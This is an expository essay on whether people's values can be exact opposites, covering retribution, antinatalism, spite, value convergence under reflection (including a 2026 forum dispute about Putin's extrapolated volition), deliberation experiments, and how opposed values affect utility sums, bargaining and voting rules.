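Most believers don't hold such values, though. About six in ten American adults told the Pew Research Center in 2021 that they believed in hell, but people can believe in hell without being glad it exists. In writings attributed to Thomas Aquinas, the saints in heaven will rejoice at the punishment of the damned because it shows God's justice and their own escape, not because they enjoy the suffering itself. Some modern Christians think of hell as a separation from God that people choose and God regrets.

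Even a believer who thinks sinners ought to burn in hell shares some preferences with a critic of that view. Suppose a sinner might repent and go to heaven, die unrepentant and be spared, or die unrepentant and burn. The believer thinks repentance is the best outcome, and a preacher who warns people about hell is trying to keep them out of it. The critic, if he accepts the story for the sake of argument, also ranks repentance first. They disagree only about the unrepentant sinner, whom the believer would rather see burn and the critic would rather see spared.

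### Whether there should be people at all

Some people think it would be better if there were no human beings. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), the philosopher David Benatar argued that coming into existence is always a harm. If someone exists, her pain is bad and her pleasure is good. If she never exists, the absence of her pain is good, but the absence of her pleasure isn't bad, because nobody is there to miss it. Benatar concluded that never existing has an advantage and no drawback compared with existing. He thinks people should stop having children so that humanity dies out.

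*Total utilitarians* think we should maximize total happiness minus total suffering. For them, an extra happy life makes the world better, and a future with trillions of happy people would be far better than one with none. Many other people think that creating a happy person is neither good nor bad.

Suppose every new life would contain 10 units of happiness and 3 of suffering. A total utilitarian values each life at +7. On a simple version of the opposing view, only new people's suffering counts, so each life is worth −3. Adding N people is then worth 7N on the first view and −3N on the second, so the two views are exact opposites on the single question of how many such people there should be.

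These values stop being exact opposites once the quality of the lives can vary too. An example is the choice between a billion of these lives and two billion lives that each contain 10 units of happiness and only 1 of suffering.

| Population | Total utilitarian | Counts only new people's suffering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion lives, 10 happiness, 3 suffering | 7 billion | −3 billion |
| 2 billion lives, 10 happiness, 1 suffering | 18 billion | −2 billion |

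Both prefer the larger population. Even the one who would rather have no people at all prefers it, because its people, though twice as many, would suffer less in total. The two could campaign together for painkillers or against torture. The opposite of both would be someone who wanted as many miserable people as possible.

But they may face a choice in which the number of people matters more than anything else. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. He argued that if our only duty were to reduce suffering, the ruler ought to use it. Smart meant this as an objection to that view. Benatar could avoid the conclusion, because he thinks death harms people who already exist. Someone who accepted the conclusion would want what a total utilitarian would regard as the worst disaster in history, even though both agree that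 suffering is bad.

Others want people to disappear for the sake of the natural world. Members of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, founded in the United States in 1991, ask people not to have children so that other species can recover. Most conservationists share their love of wild animals but don't think it outweighs human survival.

### Goods that only one person can have

Only one athlete can win a race, and only one family can own the best house in town. The economist Fred Hirsch called such things *positional goods* in 1976, because their value depends on how a person's share compares with other people's. Two people competing for a positional good want the same thing, each for themselves, as Francis I and Charles V both wanted Milan. Their aims conflict, but their values aren't inverted like those of a sadist and a kind person.

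In a survey that Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published in 1998, people at the Harvard School of Public Health chose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year and others would earn $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 and others would earn $200,000. About half preferred the first, although they could buy only half as much there.

A small model shows how opposed such people could be. Suppose Ruth values each dollar of her lead over Sam k times as much as a dollar of her own income, and Sam values his income and his lead over her in the same way. Ruth would choose the first of the two worlds only if k were above 0.4. At that value, the angle between her values and Sam's is about 122 degrees. The angle approaches 180 degrees as k grows, but for any finite k both would welcome an equal pay rise. Their values would be strict negations if they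 cared only about who was ahead and by how much, because every dollar that pleased one would then displease the other equally.

The economist David Friedman questioned whether status is a fixed quantity. As a student at Harvard, he noticed that the students who loved drama thought they were the most important people there and that everyone else was their audience, while those who loved politics thought the same about themselves. Both groups could feel on top because they measured success differently. One person's status could therefore rise by the measure they cared about without necessarily lowering someone else's status by a different measure.

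Friedman's reply works best when people weigh achievements differently. It doesn't help two actors who both want to play Hamlet, or someone who wants a particular rival to admit defeat. Nor does it help someone who wants to look down on others, since those others would have to accept a low rank in something that matters to them. Zizzo and Oswald's players could be ranked only by money, and they tended to destroy the most from whoever had the most.

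### The sadist and his victim

Suppose Max is a sadist who wants his neighbour Nora to suffer. He also wants to eat, stay healthy and avoid prison. On one argument, Max's values can't be the exact opposite of Nora's, because he wants the same ordinary things as anyone else.

The conclusion is right, but two people can want the same kind of thing without sharing a preference. Max and Nora each want to eat, but if Nora doesn't care whether Max eats, they have no common preference about his dinner. A deal is still possible because Max does care. He might leave Nora alone in return for a good enough dinner, or to avoid prison, and both would be better off than if he hurt her and went to prison.

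How much this helps Nora depends on how strong Max's ordinary wants are. Suppose she cares only about her own welfare. If Max cares as much about his own comfort as about hurting her, the angle between their values is 135 degrees. If he cares five times as much about hurting her, the angle is about 169 degrees, and they would disagree on about 94% of random choices. By the earlier test, their values are then near-opposites, and Max's ordinary wants do little to help Nora.

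Max's preferences about what happens to Nora may be the exact reverse of hers, but they needn't be. He may want her to live because he can't hurt her once she is dead, and she wants that too if her life is still worth living. In the worst cases, this agreement disappears. Buhler points to modern criminals who kept inventing new ways to torture strangers. A victim may come to prefer death while the torturer keeps her alive to prolong her suffering, so on whether she lives, each wants exactly what the other most wants to avoid.

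Max might also hate people other than Nora. If he wanted everyone to suffer and she wanted everyone to be happy, his own comfort would be one small dimension among billions, and their values would be close to strict negations. None of these experiments found anyone like this. They found people who take money from a stranger, a political opponent or a player they blame for their losses, which is far from wanting everyone to suffer.

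Spite could in theory oppose someone's values more completely than sadism does. Buhler distinguishes wanting someone to suffer from wanting to frustrate them for its own sake. If a masochist asked to be hurt, a sadist who wanted only to cause pain would agree, but one who wanted to thwart her would refuse. If a man's only aim were to thwart another person in everything, his values would by definition be the exact opposite of that person's. But in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, players who had to pay 25p to destroy a pound of another player's money spent, on average, about 15% of their own earnings on doing so and kept the rest.

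## Whether knowledge and reflection would remove the opposition

Surveys and experiments record what people want now. A player who destroyed a stranger's money might regret it after a week's thought, and a man who hopes sinners will burn in hell might stop hoping for this if he lost his faith. Some philosophers think most moral opposition would disappear if people knew more and thought more carefully. In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (Habryka 2026), Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, applied a version of this view even to dictators.

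The argument for convergence has four premises:

1. People share a psychology. Nearly everyone can feel love, anger, sympathy and shame.
2. Many of their disputes rest on mistakes about the facts or mistakes in reasoning.
3. Reflection corrects these mistakes.
4. Two people who share a psychology and have no mistakes left will want the same things, wherever they started.

Without the last premise, the argument shows only that better-informed people would agree more than people do today. This is plausible, since the two nurses stopped disagreeing about aspirin as soon as one told the other what she knew.

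The philosopher Michael Smith defended the stronger conclusion in *The Moral Problem* (1994). According to Smith, a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational, meaning that she had no false beliefs, knew every relevant truth, and had made her desires coherent. He thought all fully rational people would end up with the same desires about what to do in any given situation. As evidence, he cited the way moral argument has brought people to agree on questions that once divided them, such as slavery. He thought disputes often persist because one side takes its views from a religious authority instead of thinking freely.

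Derek Parfit made a similar claim in *On What Matters* (2011), but about beliefs instead of desires. He thought people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences such as self-interest. He expected clear thinking to count against retributive views of punishment, because he thought nobody is responsible for their acts in the way they would have to be to deserve to suffer.

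Neither case is strong. Americans ended slavery through war as well as argument, and people who grow up after such a change learn the winning view as children. Michael Moore and his critics have had decades to read one another on retribution, and they still disagree. Parfit could reply that one side still suffers from some distortion, but unless we can identify the distortion without looking at who disagrees, no evidence could count against his claim. Even if he is right, two people could both come to believe that cruelty is wrong, and one of them might still not care.

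Yudkowsky assumed less when he proposed a coherent extrapolated volition of humankind. He wanted his procedure to find any chain of moral reasoning that would persuade every open-minded person, but he didn't expect that there was one. He described three ways in which a person's extrapolated wishes can be hard to act on. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when chance events will decide whether you want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to your present self. You would readily agree with a wish at a short distance, need a long education before one at a medium distance seemed obvious, and not understand one at a long distance at all.

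We can use these terms to say which kinds of opposition reflection could remove. If Anna's wish for harsh sentences is a muddle, sorting it out may bring her closer to Carla. But two people's wishes could have no muddle, little spread and a short distance, and still be opposite. Yudkowsky recognised this danger and asked what would happen if only 20% of people turned out to be nice once their wishes were extrapolated. He doubted that most people lack any wish to be better, but he based this only on intuition, which he called "worthless reasoning".

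### A Caligula who makes no mistakes

In 1999 the philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula who aims only to make other people suffer. He knows every fact about his victims, including how their pain feels to them. He reasons without error, and further reflection would not change what he wants. If such a person is possible, full knowledge and error-free reasoning don't guarantee that people will agree on values.

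Smith would have to say that this Caligula is not fully rational, and then explain what mistake he is making. Parfit could answer that Caligula fails to see that other people's agony gives him a reason to stop. But that is a moral mistake, and neither information about the world nor logic would correct it. Even if Caligula came to see that reason, he might carry on.

The philosopher Sharon Street thinks a person's reasons come from what that person values. In 2009 she accepted the uncomfortable conclusion that a Caligula who coherently valued torture would have reason to torture people, though everyone else would have excellent reason to stop him. She also warned that he would be far stranger than any tyrant in history. Real tyrants are frightened, vain and confused, and they want many things besides other people's pain.

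If Caligula cared only about increasing suffering, his values would be the exact opposite of those of someone who cared only about reducing it. He is a good counterexample to the idea that every reasoning mind would converge on the same values. He is a weaker counterexample to the idea that all humans would, because whether any human would still resemble him after reflection is a question about psychology.

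### The order in which people learn things

In 2008 a LessWrong user called Marcello raised a different problem with Yudkowsky's proposal. Which moral arguments people trust or reject depends partly on which they hear first and what mood they are in. The same person could therefore reflect carefully twice from the same starting point and reach different conclusions.

New knowledge sometimes leaves a choice open. A comment on Habryka's post gives the example of someone who values the feeling of heat in her mouth and doesn't know that hot food and spicy food are different things. Learning the difference doesn't determine whether she will go on valuing the temperature, the spice, both or neither. Acquired tastes are similar. Most people dislike their first coffee, and they won't regret their choice whether they keep drinking it until they like it or give it up.

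The order in which someone gains knowledge and self-control could matter for much worse preferences. A forum reply to Habryka in May 2026 imagined Hitler gaining perfect knowledge and complete control over his own mind. If he gained the knowledge first, he would learn that Jews had not caused the things he blamed on them, and he might stop hating them. If he gained the control first, he might make his hatred permanent, whatever he learned later. Another user objected that he would have no reason to do this if he hated Jews only because of what he thought they had done. The hatred would then be instrumental, and he would gain nothing by making it permanent. This objection doesn't apply if he already valued the hatred for its own sake.

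Because of order dependence, the question of whether two people's informed values are opposed doesn't always have a yes-or-no answer. Suppose Anna would end up supporting retribution in 60% of the orders in which she might meet the arguments, and Carla in 30%. If their reflections were independent, they would end up on opposite sides 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). But two independent versions of Anna would also disagree 48% of the time. Most of the remaining disagreement between Anna and Carla would therefore come from the order in which they happened to meet the arguments, and little from any difference between them.

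Yudkowsky had partly allowed for this. His procedure would treat the different endings as "spread" and leave open whatever it couldn't predict. He also accepted that there might be several stable end points, and said he would be content with any that made a good place to live. Others on the forum have defended the proposal in the same way, arguing that even a random choice among the end points careful people might reach would be good. They may be right about how good the end points are, but that gives no reason to think that people would agree on one.

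### Small differences pursued to the extreme

More power and more thought could also move people's values further apart. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues this in *An Even Deeper Atheism*, starting from Yudkowsky's argument about machines. Yudkowsky thinks human value is fragile. For instance, a very powerful machine with almost the right goals, lacking only our dislike of boredom, might fill the universe with one perfect experience repeated forever.

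The argument is that two slightly different goals can favour the same options in ordinary life because the things they aim at usually occur together. A machine that searches through vastly more options will find some where one occurs without the other. The best option for one goal may then be no better than a random option for the other.

Carlsmith points out that nothing in this reasoning is specific to machines. People's values differ slightly too, and some of his friends would be happy with the repeated perfect experience. Yudkowsky also argues that failed predictions correct a machine's false beliefs but not its goals. Carlsmith asks why the same wouldn't be true of a person sorting out the tensions among her own values. One could answer that people's values would converge if they reflected, but he calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

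Scott Alexander compared moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco area that share a track for several stops, then split and end in distant towns. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the example of a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty. With enough power, the utilitarian might replace human beings with something that produces pleasure more efficiently, the Christian might devote most of the world's resources to glorifying God, and each would regard the other's future as a disaster.

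Two people who saw almost no value in each other's ideals would disagree terribly, but their values would not be exact opposites. Suppose each values a galaxy filled with their own ideal at 1, one filled with the other's ideal at 0.01, and an empty one at 0. They are exact opposites over how to divide a fixed number of inhabited galaxies, because switching a galaxy from one ideal to the other raises its value by 0.99 for one person and lowers it by 0.99 for the other. Yet both would rather fill an empty galaxy with either ideal than leave it empty. Katja Grace, who wrote most of the AI Impacts page, has a simpler example, in which one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Both can have what they want if there is enough energy to do both jobs.

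Carlsmith also mentions classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who care only or mainly about reducing suffering. The two groups often read the same blogs and think in the same style, but at the extreme, classical utilitarians want endless bliss and negative utilitarians want nothing to exist. This opposition is real, because they disagree about whether most new lives are worth creating. But power could also weaken it, because if people learned to create lives without suffering, someone who counted only suffering would have no objection to them. She would still object if each life carried even a tiny risk of suffering, since that risk adds up over trillions of lives.

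In these examples, power changes people's options but not their values. Reflection can change their values too, and it could turn a difference of weight into near-opposition. Suppose one person weights justice at 10 and mercy at 1, and another does the reverse, so their values are 79 degrees apart. Both find it uncomfortable to be pulled two ways, so each decides that the weaker value was only a sentimental habit and drops it, which puts their values 90 degrees apart. Then the first person decides that mercy to the guilty is unjust, the second decides that strict justice is cruel, and each gives the other's favourite value a weight of −7. Their values are now 160 degrees apart, which makes them near-opposites, although neither person has made a factual mistake.

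This is only a possibility, and a person could just as easily resolve the tension by giving the weaker value more weight. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would make a far better future than a machine with an arbitrary goal, and he doesn't endorse the bleak conclusion.

Carlsmith adds in a later essay that people's values include views about how to treat those who disagree. He imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people whose one oddity is that they spend their money on paperclips and stack them in their garages. Most of us wouldn't want to live like that, but we wouldn't think their tastes gave us a right to take over their gardens. If tolerance of this kind survived reflection, people could have very different ideals without fighting over them. Tolerance doesn't help with preferences about others, though, because someone who wants his neighbours to suffer can't satisfy that wish while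 leaving them alone.

### The 2026 dispute about Putin

Habryka asked what Vladimir Putin would want if he could learn any fact, make himself wiser, and stop worrying about losing power. He guesses that the vast majority of people, including most whom we call evil, would want a future full of happy, flourishing beings. But he doesn't think every mind would converge, and he allows that people might diverge a great deal. He claims only that Putin's future would be much better than an empty one, or one that followed the values of an animal or a current AI system.

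On this view, much of what a dictator does is meant to keep him in power. He has to pay off cronies, crush rivals and fake elections, and Habryka doubts that Putin enjoys any of it for its own sake. Putin also has friends and presumably people he loves. Leaders rise to the top mostly through competence rather than cruelty. People also tend to exaggerate how wicked foreign leaders are, much as Americans overestimate how many of their political opponents approve of cheating on a spouse.

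Many commenters disagreed. Thane Ruthenis wrote that he would expect Putin controlling a superhuman AI to be worse than human extinction. Three disagreements recur in the thread.

Ruthenis and Habryka disagree about whether some people value cruelty for its own sake. Ruthenis thinks that plenty of people enjoy terrorising others or having an outgroup to be cruel to, and that some religious zealots want there to be people in hell. Habryka replies that such zealots would have to keep believing in hell after learning everything there is to know, which few people would do. Ruthenis answers that hell might have become the zealot's idea of a just world, so that he would still want it after learning that there was no God. Another commenter suggests asking whether people would still want something if it stopped feeling good. Nobody wants to watch films they don't enjoy, but parents look after their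 children even when it is miserable. He guesses that bullying is more like watching films, but he isn't sure enough to risk the world on it.

The next disagreement is over whether cruelty grows with resources. Habryka accepted that a powerful man who hates someone called Bob might torture Bob for ever, but argued that he would need only one Bob, leaving nearly all his resources free for better things. One commenter answered that this makes hatred too rational. A man obsessed with Bob might be furious that Bob wasn't suffering even more, and once the pain had reached its limit, he could add to it only by making more Bobs. Habryka called this a dysfunctional loop that few people would endorse on reflection. The commenter replied that the man might realize that giving up his hatred would spare Bob, and refuse for that reason.

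Ruthenis pointed out that kindness might not grow either. If a ruler with a billion planets wants one for his victims and the rest for flourishing, there is far more good than bad. But if he is selfish, he may want one planet for himself and his terrified court, and leave the others empty. Habryka answered that most people want children, and want their children to have children, which would eventually fill the empty planets.

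The disputants disagree most about how common such people are. Habryka thinks a real taste for other people's suffering is extremely rare, and puts the chance that Putin has it at about 3%. The reply in May gives a very rough estimate that 5% to 50% of people would still value suffering for its own sake, and that they would be overrepresented among the powerful. One person who answered it put the share of people with a lasting wish for large-scale suffering below 5%. Another guessed that sadism outweighs empathy in about 1% of people, and in perhaps 10% of those who reach great power.

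None of these figures comes from a measurement. The experiments on spite and cruelty can't provide one, because they last about an hour, involve no reflection and put little at stake. Theory doesn't settle it either. Yudkowsky once argued that evolution makes human minds alike, because sexual reproduction shuffles genes and would break up any complex mental machinery that only some people inherited. But a commenter on Habryka's post noted that evolution can also keep two types in balance. Psychopaths, for example, may do well while they are rare and unrecognised, but badly once they are common. Another commenter observed that feelings about other people range from compassion through indifference to pleasure in their pain, which would lead us to expect that some people do enjoy others' pain.

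Even if 1% is the right figure, about 80 million people would still want others to suffer after any amount of reflection. Habryka could be right about Putin and nearly everybody else, and this would still be true. These people needn't be anyone's exact opposites, just as Max didn't have to be Nora's, but their preferences about others would still be inverted after reflection.

Some of the disagreement in the thread is about values. One commenter would prefer no future to a paradise in which one person is tortured for as long as physically possible. Habryka thinks that enough happy lives would outweigh the torture. They could agree on exactly what Putin would do and still disagree about whether to welcome it. Others doubted that the question would ever arise, because a man like Putin might use his power without reflecting on his values.

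### What happens when people deliberate

Some experiments have given people a few days to learn and think, though none can give them perfect knowledge and centuries of reflection. In September 2019, a project called America in One Room, run by the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues, brought 523 registered voters from a random national sample to a hotel near Dallas for a long weekend. They read briefings with arguments for and against various proposals, discussed them in small groups with moderators, and questioned experts and politicians. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions as the participants but did not attend.

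Opinions moved a long way, mostly towards the other party. Before the weekend, about 80% of the Republicans wanted to require undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to live in the United States. Afterwards about 40% did. Democrats' support for a federal minimum wage of $15 fell from over 80% to about 60%. Republicans and Democrats also felt warmer towards each other.

In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study in *Science* that used an AI system as the mediator. More than 5,700 people in Britain took part, mostly in groups of about five. Each person wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted several statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them and chose the one with the best overall support. The members criticised it, and the system revised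 it. People preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process.

Both studies support the idea that many disputes rest on poor information or on never having heard the other side's case, but they are much weaker evidence that people's values converge. A Republican who changed his mind about immigration may have learned how much it would cost to send people home, and may still care about the same things. The weekend covered only immigration, health care, the economy, foreign policy and the environment, so it didn't test disputes such as abortion, where people seem most likely to want opposite things. The organisers also chose the briefings, and people may give more moderate answers because they have spent four days being polite to one another.

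Agreeing to a statement shows even less. A retributivist and a critic of retribution could both sign "Sentences should not be harsher than the crime", the retributivist because he thinks criminals deserve that much and no more, and the critic because he wants to limit their suffering. A mediator that picks the wording people are most likely to accept will tend to find sentences like this. They can be very useful to a group that has to act, but the retributivist and the critic still disagree about whether the murderer's pain is good.

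To find out whether deliberation changes values, researchers could test people's choices among outcomes and gambles before and after the weekend. If the angles between people's values shrank, the discussion would have brought their values closer together. If their choices stayed the same while their opinions on policy converged, the discussion would have corrected their beliefs without changing their values.

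## What opposed values do to sums, votes and bargains

People who still disagree after discussion may have to live under a single decision. A pair of people with exactly opposite values can make some aggregation rules useless but has no effect on others.

The judges in the murder case can serve as a test. As before, Anna rates twenty years in prison at 1, five years at 0.7 and the island at 0. Carla, her exact opposite, rates them at 0, 0.3 and 1. The other version of Carla, here called Paula, also rates five years at 0.7, so her values only partly invert Anna's.

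### Adding utilities

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi considered a group that chooses among gambles as consistently as von Neumann and Morgenstern's ideal individual. He added one condition to tie the group to its members: if every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, apart from a constant that affects no choice:

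W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

If the group also prefers every Pareto improvement, we can take all the weights to be positive. The theorem doesn't fix their sizes. The forum essay *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* compares this to an election where everyone has a vote but some votes count for more.

For exact opposites, we can choose scales on which u₂ = −u₁. The sum is then

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ = (w₁ − w₂)u₁

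If the weights are equal, the weighted sum is zero for every outcome, and the group is indifferent among all sentences and all gambles. If Anna's weight is larger, whether by 51 to 49 or by 100 to 1, the group makes every choice as Anna would.

The sum can't favour five years, even though it looks like the natural compromise. Anna and Carla are both indifferent between five years and a retrial with a 70% chance of twenty years, so Harsanyi's condition requires the group to be indifferent too. The group must therefore rank five years between twenty years and the island, whether it prefers twenty years to the island, as Anna does, or the island to twenty years, as Carla does.

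Paula's case is different. The table gives the weighted sums when Anna has half the weight and when she has 60% of it.

| Sentence | Anna and Carla, 50/50 | Anna and Carla, 60/40 | Anna and Paula, 50/50 | Anna and Paula, 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty years | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Five years | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The island | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With Anna and Paula, five years ranks first as long as Anna's share of the weight is between 30% and 70%, so a small change in the weights doesn't give either of them everything she wants.

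In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised an objection to Harsanyi's theorem that is strongest when people's values are exact opposites. With equal weights, the group is indifferent between giving Anna her favourite sentence for certain and tossing a coin between her favourite and Carla's. Many people would think the coin fairer, because it gives both of them a chance. Harsanyi's group can't prefer it, because the group likes the two sentences equally, and a consistent chooser never prefers a gamble to all of its possible results. Anna and Paula hardly need the coin, since they both prefer five years, but Anna and Carla have no other option that resembles a compromise.

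### How strongly people feel

Sixty people in a village mildly want the church bells to ring at night. Forty want silence, and they care twice as much because the bells wake them. If we give the sixty a strength of 1 and the forty a strength of 2, the total for ringing is 60 × 1 − 40 × 2 = −20, so the village should keep the bells quiet.

Suppose we instead rescale everyone's utilities so that each person's worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1. The bells are the only issue, so each villager's preference now has a strength of 1. The total is 60 − 40 = 20, so the bells should ring, even though nobody has changed their mind.

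The result of rescaling depends on which outcomes are on the list, even though giving everybody the same range sounds fair. Suppose the village may also lose its clinic. The sixty care three times as much about the clinic as about the bells, while the forty all see a doctor elsewhere and don't care about it. The bells now take up a quarter of each bell-lover's range but the whole of each light sleeper's. The total becomes 60 × 0.25 − 40 = −25, so the bells should again be silent, even if the clinic was never going to close.

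A light sleeper's choices among gambles can't show how strong her preference is compared with her neighbour's, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the economist Kenneth Arrow thought "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another.

Others think this goes too far. Few people doubt that a prisoner minds being tortured more than a passer-by minds a light drizzle. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends such comparisons between people as common sense and a practical need, and draws on Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice. Treating these increases as equal for everyone would give us a common unit. Lehtinen, in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, argues that comparing utilities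 is also legitimate when judging voting rules.

Edgeworth's unit of happiness works better for the case of the bells than for the case of the murderer. Light sleepers would be happier with a quiet night, and we can at least imagine measuring how much happier. But Anna may want the murderer to serve twenty years even if she will never hear what became of him. Her happiness would then be the same whether or not he served them, so her preference has no strength when measured in happiness.

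Harsanyi's own answer was to imagine an impartial person who has an equal chance of being anyone in the group. That person would want the highest average utility, which gives everybody the same weight. But to work out the average, this person has to compare how much losing matters to Anna with how much it matters to Carla, and the equal chances don't provide that comparison.

Nebel's comment on Harsanyi's theorem describes a different idea from the philosopher John Broome. When we judge that a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another, we are already comparing their good, and the theorem's weights record the comparison. This works less well for exact opposites, because the group's decisions reveal only which weight is larger. A group that always sides with Anna could give her a weight of 5 and her opponent a weight of 4, or 1,000 and 1.

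A mistake about how strongly people feel matters much more when their values are exact opposites than when their values differ only in weight. If two people both want fewer burglaries and less surveillance, the mistake may put a few too many cameras on the street. If their values are exact opposites and the weights are close, it can give everything to the wrong person.

### Unanimity and bargaining

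A rule that allows only Pareto improvements doesn't need a common scale, but no change is a Pareto improvement when two people's values are exact opposites. For Anna and Carla, the rule never ranks one sentence above another, so it can't rule out even a terrible one, and judges could keep their current practice indefinitely, whatever it is.

Bargaining theory gives a more definite answer. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two people should choose, among the outcomes that leave neither worse off than if they failed to agree, the one with the largest value of

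(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

where d₁ and d₂ are what the two people get from the *fallback*, the outcome if they don't agree. Doubling all of one person's numbers doubles every product and leaves the choice the same, so this rule avoids comparisons between people as well.

Suppose that if the judges can't agree, they toss a coin between twenty years and the island. The coin toss is worth 0.5 to each of them. Five years is worth 0.7 to both Anna and Paula, so each gains 0.2 and the product of their gains is 0.04. No other sentence or lottery gives a higher product, so they settle on five years. With Carla, five years would give Anna a gain of 0.2 and Carla a loss of 0.2. Any outcome that is better than the coin toss for Anna or Carla is worse for the other by the same amount. Anna and Carla could replace the coin toss with another outcome that both consider equally good, but neither has any reason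 to.

When two people's values are exactly opposed, the fallback therefore decides the outcome. If the man goes to the island when the judges fail to sentence him, Carla gets her favourite outcome by staying at home. She and her opposite would contest the fallback, but they can't bargain about that either, because any change that one of them prefers is worse for the other.

Anna and Carla can't use threats to reach a bargain either. A threat works when someone can do something that hurts both sides, as in Schelling's cases of war. But whatever hurts Anna pleases Carla, so Carla would do it anyway if she could, and she wouldn't stop in return for a concession worth less to her than doing it.

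A fallback can also prevent a bargain between people who are only partly opposed. If failure to agree sends the man to the island, Paula won't bargain with Anna about the sentence, because the island is also Paula's favourite outcome. But if they both care about another subject, Anna could offer Paula a concession on it. Carla is Anna's opposite on every subject, so adding subjects gives them nothing to exchange.

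### Votes, cycles and deadlock

Suppose three voters are deciding whether to use an empty plot for a school, a park or a car park.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | School | Park | Car park |
| 2 | Park | Car park | School |
| 3 | Car park | School | Park |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer the school to the park, so the school wins by two to one. The park beats the car park, also by two to one. But the car park beats the school by the same margin, because voters 2 and 3 prefer it. Whichever option the group chooses, a majority would rather have another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of *majority cycle* in 1785.

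In 1951 Arrow proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. He looked for a rule that turns people's rankings into a group ranking and meets five conditions:

1. It works whatever rankings people have.
2. It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. No single person's preferences always decide the group's.
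5. The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

When there are at least three options and more than one person, no rule meets all five.

Majority voting still produces a consistent ranking when two camps hold exactly opposite values, so exact opposites aren't the worst case for Arrow. Suppose 60 people rank the options school, park, car park, and the other 40 rank them in exactly the reverse order. The school beats the park, the park beats the car park, and the school beats the car park, each by 60 to 40, so the group's ranking is the larger camp's ranking. If the camps are equal, every contest is a tie, which is a deadlock but not a contradiction. If people could only ever belong to one of these two camps, majority voting would meet Arrow's other four conditions.

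The cycle comes from people who partly agree. Any two of the three voters share exactly one preference. Voters 1 and 2, for example, both prefer the park to the car park, which gives the park its majority over the car park. Each of the three majorities is a different pair of voters, and the three majority preferences cannot all hold in a single ranking.

In the 1960s, economists worked out which limits on the rankings people can choose make majority voting consistent. Inada (1969) studied this problem in *The Simple Majority Decision Rule*. One of the conditions associated with him, *antagonistic preferences*, covers a group split between a ranking and its exact reverse. The same year, Amartya Sen and Prasanta Pattanaik included that case in a broader condition, the *extremal restriction*. It requires that if anyone ranks x first, y second and z last, then everyone who prefers z to x ranks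 them z, y, x. Voters 1 and 2 break this rule because voter 2 prefers the car park to the school but ranks the park first, whereas voter 1's exact opposite would rank it second.

Majority voting can yield a consistent ranking even when preferences meet none of Inada's or Sen and Pattanaik's conditions, as an example in Hou (2022) shows. Strong feelings about a single option can be enough to prevent a cycle. A cycle among three options requires each to be some voter's middle choice, so it can't happen if every voter ranks the same option either first or last. Jean-Marie Le Pen, the far-right politician, seems to have had roughly this effect in French presidential elections, because so many voters either admired or detested him.

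A weighted sum never produces a cycle either, because it gives each option a single number, and numbers can't form a circle in which each is larger than the next. It avoids Arrow's theorem by using strengths of preference, which the rules covered by the theorem don't use. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests that the assumption that preferences can't be compared between people may not apply to AI systems. That would help only if such a system had information beyond people's choices, because even a perfect record of everything Anna and Carla would ever choose wouldn't put their utilities on one scale.

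### Whether reversed ballots should cancel

If two people rank the options in exactly opposite orders, it seems their ballots should cancel and leave the decision to everyone else. Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025), in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, call this principle *neutral reversal*, a name they take from the mathematician Donald Saari. The idea is that each ballot helps or hurts each option by some amount, and the reversed ballot undoes that effect.

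Some common voting rules violate it. Suppose three voters rank the options y, x, z and two rank them x, y, z. In a *plurality* election, where only first choices count, y wins by three votes to two. Now add two pairs of opposites, with one voter in each pair ranking the options x, y, z and the other z, y, x. The table also shows the *Borda count*, which gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a last.

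| | Five voters | After adding two opposed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| First choices for x, y and z | 2, 3, 0 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Borda points for x, y and z | 7, 8, 0 | 11, 12, 4 |
| Votes for y against x alone | 3 to 2 | 5 to 4 |

Each opposed pair adds two Borda points to every option and one vote to each side of every head-to-head contest, so y stays ahead by the same margin. But x now wins the plurality election, even though nobody likes y any less, because the opposed voters all rank x or z first.

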